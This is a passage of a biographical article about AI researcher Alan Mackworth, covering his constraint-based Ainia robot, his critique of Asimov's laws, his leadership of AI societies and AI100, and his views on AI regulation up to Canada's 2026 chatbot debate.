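The best-documented test of the approach on a real robot is Ainia, which Muyan-Özçelik and Mackworth (2004), in *Situated Robot Design with Prioritized Constraints*, built to find, chase and kick a red ball. Ainia had a wheeled base that could turn on the spot but couldn't move sideways, and a camera on a motorised neck. Pinar Muyan-Özçelik gave it four constraints, in order of priority:

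1. The ball is in the camera image.
2. The ball is in the centre of the image.
3. The base faces the same way as the camera.
4. The robot is at the ball.

Each of the four constraints had a small program module that tried to satisfy it, and all four modules ran at once. When two modules sent different commands to the same motor, a component called an arbiter chose between them, letting the lower-priority command through only if the higher-priority constraints were satisfied. The four constraints and their order made the robot chase the ball without a separate routine for chasing.

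In one demonstration, Ainia was rolling towards the ball when a person kicked it away. The second constraint no longer held, so its module stopped the robot and moved the camera until the ball was central again. The third module then began to turn the base, which also swung the camera off the ball, so the two modules alternated until both constraints held. Ainia then drove forward and kicked the ball. It could also tell the ball from a red book by its shape.

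Muyan-Özçelik developed the controller in simulation, where the robot repeatedly found and kicked the ball, and then used it unchanged on the real robot, with the same result. This is encouraging because controllers often depend on details of a simulation that don't hold in a real room. But she and Mackworth don't report the number of trials or the success rate, and they say Ainia could fail if the ball was too fast or too far away, or if other round red objects were nearby.

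Ainia could also bump into things and fall over, a more serious problem for a method meant to make robots safer. Muyan-Özçelik and Mackworth proposed adding a safety constraint that would take priority over the other four. They also expected a full soccer player to need priorities that change during a game, since it has to defend as well as attack.

### Can a robot do the right thing?

Mackworth thought this research was relevant to robot ethics. In his address he asked how people should act ethically when they design, build and deploy robots, how robots should decide what to do as they become more autonomous, and what ethical issues arise when people interact with robots, including whether robots should have rights.

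The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had given a well-known answer to the first two questions, which was that every manufacturer would have to build three laws into its robots. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

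Mackworth called Asimov's laws of robotics naive, though he didn't blame Asimov, who was writing very early. Asimov never put the laws in a formal language, and many of his plots depend on the difference between a literal and a sensible reading. Mackworth's main objection was that the laws assume technical abilities that nobody has. To obey the first law, a robot would have to predict the consequences of everything it might do or fail to do. Its designers would need a way to impose the law on its behaviour and then check that it could comply. He said much of the later discussion of robot ethics had the same weakness. In his chapter "Architectures and Ethics for Robots", published in the book *Machine Ethics* (2011), he offered constraint satisfaction as a "firmer technical foundation" for proposed codes of robot ethics.

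His argument is convincing up to a point, because a rule that nobody can check gives little protection, however wise it is. But Ainia also shows how much work would remain. Muyan-Özçelik and Mackworth note that Asimov's laws are themselves constraints in order of priority, so arbiters like Ainia's could in principle enforce that order. The constraints would be harder to implement, because no sensor measures harm the way a camera can measure whether a ball is in the centre of an image.

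A strict order of priority also causes problems. If there is no ball in the room, Ainia keeps searching and never gets to its other constraints. Similarly, a robot that put preventing all harm to humans first might never obey a command, because somebody is always in danger somewhere. A fixed order also doesn't let a robot weigh a small risk against a large benefit, as people usually do. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (2024) describes software agents that plan under ethical norms. The agents' behaviour and the amount of computing they needed depended on how the designers represented the norms. When a norm conflicted with a task, the agents needed a further level of reasoning about their own goals and plans.

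Mackworth was careful about what his methods could prove. Mackworth (1996) wrote in *Constraint-Based Design of Embedded Intelligent Systems* that a robot designed to satisfy constraints, together with its environment, "can be proven correct". In his later address, he said that robots can do the right thing "almost always, and we can prove it, sometimes". For Ainia, he said, it was possible to prove "in certain circumstances" that the robot would keep returning to kick the ball. Any such proof is about a model, so even if the proof is valid, the robot may still miss if the floor is more slippery than the model assumes.

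With Robert St-Aubin and Joel Friedman, Mackworth used probability to extend constraint nets to noisy sensors, unpredictable motion and outside disturbances. He said that real robots would never come with 100 percent guarantees, and that people need "within-epsilon" guarantees, in which the chance of failure is below some small, stated limit. Verification can establish whether a robot stays within that limit, but someone still has to decide what limit is acceptable. Even a small risk adds up, since a robot with a one in a thousand chance of an accident on each trip has about a 63 percent chance of at least one accident over a thousand independent trips.

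Ainia was also an easy case because people wrote its four modules by hand, and each module had one job. A neural network trained to chase a ball might have no separate part for each constraint. A proof would then have to cover the whole network, as well as the robot's body and surroundings.

### The smart wheelchair

Mackworth later worked with Pooja Viswanathan, James Little and Alex Mihailidis on a robotic wheelchair for older people with cognitive impairments. The system, called NOAH (Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help), used cameras and other sensors to work out where it was, map its surroundings and help its user get around safely. They published a pilot study with older adults in 2011 and case studies of users with dementia in 2012.

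In his address, Mackworth said liability was a major reason smart wheelchairs weren't already available. He said it was almost impossible to get an insurance company to back a project or product, and he thought the same problem explained why carmakers were introducing intelligent technology so slowly. A within-epsilon guarantee might help, since an insurer can price a known risk much more easily than an unknown one.

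## Which AI societies did he lead, and what has he said about governing AI?

Mackworth raised the problem of insurance while speaking as president of AAAI. By then he had helped run AI societies for more than twenty years. These societies hold conferences, publish journals and magazines, give awards, and ask governments for research money.

| Society | What it does | Mackworth's offices |
|---|---|---|
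| CSCSI, now CAIAC | Represents AI researchers in Canada and holds a national conference | Vice-president and president |
| IJCAI | Runs the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence | Conference chair in 1985; president, trustee and executive committee member |
| AAAI | Holds conferences and smaller symposia, publishes *AI Magazine* and speaks for the field in Washington | President; gave his presidential address in 2007 |

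CAIAC's award notice lists all these offices but gives a year only for the 1985 conference. That was the ninth IJCAI, and its proceedings included Peter Cheeseman's "In Defense of Probability". In his AAAI address, Mackworth named Cheeseman and Judea Pearl among the people who had persuaded AI researchers to take uncertainty seriously.

Mackworth succeeded Ron Brachman as president of AAAI. CS-Can and CAIDA both call him the society's first Canadian president, but they may not be independent sources, because CAIDA was announcing an award from CS-Can and referred readers to CS-Can for details. Mackworth called himself only "a Canadian president". Still, AAAI dates from 1979 and had few presidents before him, so somebody would probably have noticed a mistake.

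### The AAAI presidency

When Mackworth became president, AAAI was still called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, although about a third of its members and about half of its conference attendees weren't American. About half of the papers also came from outside the United States. Mackworth asked whether these people felt welcome. He found this "a little tricky" to ask as a Canadian, but his American colleagues assured him that the question was essential. The society changed its name to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and kept its initials.

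The society's leaders expected "a bit of a firestorm" over dropping "American" from AAAI's name, but it never came. Mackworth says over 90 percent of the members were in favour, though he doesn't explain how the society measured this. Many AI societies in other countries also supported the change, even though the renamed AAAI might compete with them for members.

AAAI kept its national duties under the new name. Mackworth said it still had to argue for AI research in Washington and work with the Computing Research Association on science funding in the United States and Canada. It also had regional and international roles, and he wanted it to coordinate better with other AI societies, two of which he has led. These roles can conflict. For instance, a society that asks Congress for money to keep America ahead in AI can't easily also represent its members in other countries.

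In 2007, AAAI's council and planning board set up a working group to develop the association's first formal strategic plan. The group was still at work when Mackworth published his address in 2009. He listed broad goals, such as supporting research and reaching the public, and some specific problems. One was that most undergraduate programmes didn't offer AI until the third year, and he thought teaching it earlier might attract more students to computer science.

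Open access to research papers was a harder problem. Free papers would reach more readers, but access to papers was one of the main benefits of membership, so the society might lose members if it made them free. Martha Pollack, the president-elect, led a task force to consider the options.

Mackworth also wanted AI researchers to be more open to neighbouring fields. He said that early AI researchers, himself included, had insisted they were doing "important symbolic work" and had pushed aside control theory and pattern recognition. His constraint nets had since borrowed methods from control theory, and he now welcomed statistics, machine learning, neuroscience and psychology as well. He thought AI could absorb them easily because its researchers organise their work around problems and can take useful methods from any discipline.

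### AI for health, ageing and the environment

Near the end of the address, Mackworth said that AI researchers could no longer ignore global problems such as climate change, poverty, food production, health and ageing populations. Several of his suggestions used existing AI methods.

Mackworth proposed using combinatorial auctions to match energy supply with demand and to trade carbon offsets. In these auctions, people bid on packages of items instead of on each item separately, which helps when items are worth more together, as with radio licences for neighbouring regions. They were already used in logistics and to allocate radio spectrum. He also suggested sensors and controllers that would save energy in buildings, and AI models of possible climates.

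He expected large benefits from self-driving cars. They could use existing highways more efficiently, so governments wouldn't have to pave over farmland, and they could reduce the 4,000 or so deaths on Canadian roads each year. They could also coordinate with one another at intersections instead of waiting for traffic lights. He cited simulations by Dresner and Stone suggesting this might let two to three times as much traffic through a city.

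For health, he pointed to NeuroArm, a surgical robot. Because it has no magnetic parts, a surgeon can use it to operate on a patient inside an MRI scanner and see the tumour in real time. For older people, he described smart wheelchairs, robotic companions and assistants for nurses in long-term care.

He warned AI researchers not to arrive "as experts telling people how to solve their problems". He thought it would be better to make AI tools easier to learn, so that people who already understood a problem could judge whether machine learning would help. This is sensible advice, and he followed some of it by making his textbook and teaching software free. But he didn't estimate what most of his proposals would cost or how much good they would do, so the address is more useful as a list of research topics than as a guide to which should come first.

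### The One Hundred Year Study

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a study of AI and society, also grew out of AAAI. In 2008 and 2009, an AAAI panel considered the long-term future of AI, but according to AI100, its questions proved too large for a single study. Eric Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014.

Mackworth was one of the seven experts on the first standing committee of the 100-Year Study on AI, UBC reported in *CS Professor Alan Mackworth Helps Launch 100-Year Study on AI*. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) dates the launch to December 2014. Barbara Grosz of Harvard was the committee's first chair. In a statement published by Future Timeline (2014), Mackworth said the study would give researchers a place to discuss serious questions about how people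 design and use AI and how it affects the economy and society.

The standing committee chooses the questions, and every five years it recruits a separate study panel to answer them. The panel's members build AI systems or study their effects on society. The first panel, under Peter Stone, published its report in September 2016. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a colleague of Mackworth's at UBC, helped write it. The second report, published in September 2021, answered 12 standing questions and two from workshops, according to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021). Each new panel answers the standing questions again, so readers can compare experts' answers over time.

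The drawback of a five-year gap between reports is that a lot can happen in that time. The 2021 report came out 14 months before ChatGPT, and the next one wasn't due until 2026. In October 2026, AI100's website still listed that report as "coming soon".

The committee also started the AI Index, which collects data on AI for policymakers, researchers, executives and journalists. The index publishes an annual report, which partly makes up for the long wait between studies. UBC Computer Science reports that Mackworth served on the index's advisory committee and was the only Canadian invited to write a commentary for its first report.

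He also served as vice-chair and chair of the standing committee, according to CS-Can, which doesn't give the years. He must have become chair after Grosz, and had left the post by October 2026, when Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto held it.

### From helpful robots to a "Trojan horse"

Over time, Mackworth has voiced much more concern in public about the dangers of AI. In his AAAI address, he said reporters usually began by asking whether robots would take over and keep people as pets. He called such fear a "moral panic" and thought researchers should calm it by pointing to helpful robots.

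Mackworth argued that robots that can perceive, think and act disturb people, even when they do no harm, because they hurt human pride. In his account, Copernicus had already done so by moving the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin by giving humans an animal ancestry, and Marx and Freud by arguing that people are less free than they suppose.

But he took some worries seriously. He recalled the scene in *Modern Times* in which a machine force-feeds a factory worker, played by Charlie Chaplin, so that his lunch won't hold up production. Mackworth thought Chaplin was making a serious point, that technology can alienate and repress people. Mackworth also said that the robots people choose to build will change society, and that their makers have a duty to consider how.

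Around the time AI100 began, the CBC interviewed him about the popular fear that AI will turn on its creators. He gave a forecast a little later in UBC Magazine's *Yesterday's Tomorrow*, published after Google's AlphaGo program had beaten a top Go player. Asked whether AI would be benevolent, harmful or neither, he sided with "the benign and the benevolent". He expected people to learn to control robots, many of which would be "virtual robots", software assistants that would help people achieve their goals, keep them safe and give them more time to be creative.

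Peter Danielson, a UBC ethicist whom the magazine also interviewed, was less confident about control. He argued that a military robot could never really comply with the laws of war, even if programmed with them, because innocence is too complicated for a robot to recognise. Asimov's first law has the same problem, since it requires a robot to recognise harm.

Mackworth also underestimated how soon AI would advance. In January 2018 he said real progress was at least another decade or two away, according to UBC News' *Why white-collar jobs are safe from AI* (2018), which summarised a *Financial Post* article. ChatGPT was in public use less than five years later.

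Generative AI had changed Mackworth's tone by the time he contributed to *Should we be excited or worried about the rise of AI?*, a UBC alumni magazine article from 2023 or later in which six UBC professors each gave a short answer. He granted that generative AI creates significant value, but called it "a dangerous Trojan horse". He listed its harms as theft of intellectual property, bias, deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, false promises, fraud and "massive manipulation", and thought that reining them in was urgent.

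All of these harms can happen while people are in control of AI, as when a fraudster uses it to imitate somebody's voice. So Mackworth may not have changed his mind about whether people can control robots, but he had become more worried about what people would do with AI. Liane Gabora, a psychologist who also answered the magazine's question, made a similar distinction. She didn't expect AI to dominate humans soon, because she sees it as a tool, but she thought it would magnify the risks from nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

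Mackworth compared AI to fire, which people have learned, "imperfectly", to exploit and control. In the AAAI address he had used *Frankenstein* as a symbol of the public's fear of technology. Now he called Mary Shelley's use of fire in the novel "a salutary lesson". He still hoped AI would help the environment, including by reducing some of the damage from fire.

The comparison is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't show what the regulation should be. Societies control fire through building codes, inspections and fire brigades, and they adopted many of these only after disasters. Mackworth didn't suggest what the equivalents for AI would be or who should enforce them. CS-Can praises him for "advocating for policies that guide the use of AI to benefit society", but doesn't name the policies.

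### Canada's chatbot debate in 2026

In early 2026, after the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account and banned the user before the attack. The federal government called the company's representatives to Ottawa. Within days, Canadians were debating whether AI companies should have to report dangerous users to the police, and The Law Bytes Podcast (2026) devoted an episode to the privacy risks this would pose.

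Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, and the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, within two days. In *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, the health ethicist Bélisle-Pipon (2026) objected that Altman was offering changes inside the company instead of government oversight.

Reporting users is difficult because very few people who write something alarming go on to hurt anyone. Suppose a company monitors a million users, ten of whom are planning violence, and its system catches all ten but also flags one harmless user in a thousand. It will flag about a thousand harmless people, so roughly 99 percent of its reports would be false alarms. If the company reports only the clearest threats to the police, it will report fewer innocent people but may miss some of the ten.

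That February, *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* listed Mackworth among the academics journalists could consult, giving his subjects as AI technology, safety, regulation and ethics. In *Can Canada constrain AI?*, a May interview with UBC Science's magazine *Focus*, he discussed the challenges of regulating AI, whether it makes sense to ban people below a certain age from using it, and how companies train chatbots to flag people who may be dangerous. The federal government released its national AI strategy on 4 June, according to UBC News (*UBC experts on the federal government's AI strategy*, 2026).

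### Career honours

Mackworth won the Killam Research Prize in 2001. The Royal Society of Canada elected him to its Academy of Science in 2009. In its profile of him, the society credits his constraint satisfaction algorithms with opening up constraint programming as a discipline, and also recognises his soccer robots and his work on constraint-based agents. He is also a fellow of AAAI, CAIAC and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports long-term research by teams from different institutions.

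Mackworth has two lifetime achievement awards. CAIAC gave him the first in 2010 for his contributions to AI, and to the Canadian AI community in particular. It had already given him a Distinguished Service Award when it was called CSCSI. CS-Can gave him the second for 2022, as UBC reported in May 2023. That award recognizes research, teaching, service or any combination, and his citation covers all three.

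AGE-WELL, a Canadian research network on technology and ageing, made Mackworth the first recipient of its Honorary Fellow Award for his work on technology for older people, according to UBC Computer Science. He has also chaired the international committee that advises AGE-WELL on its science.
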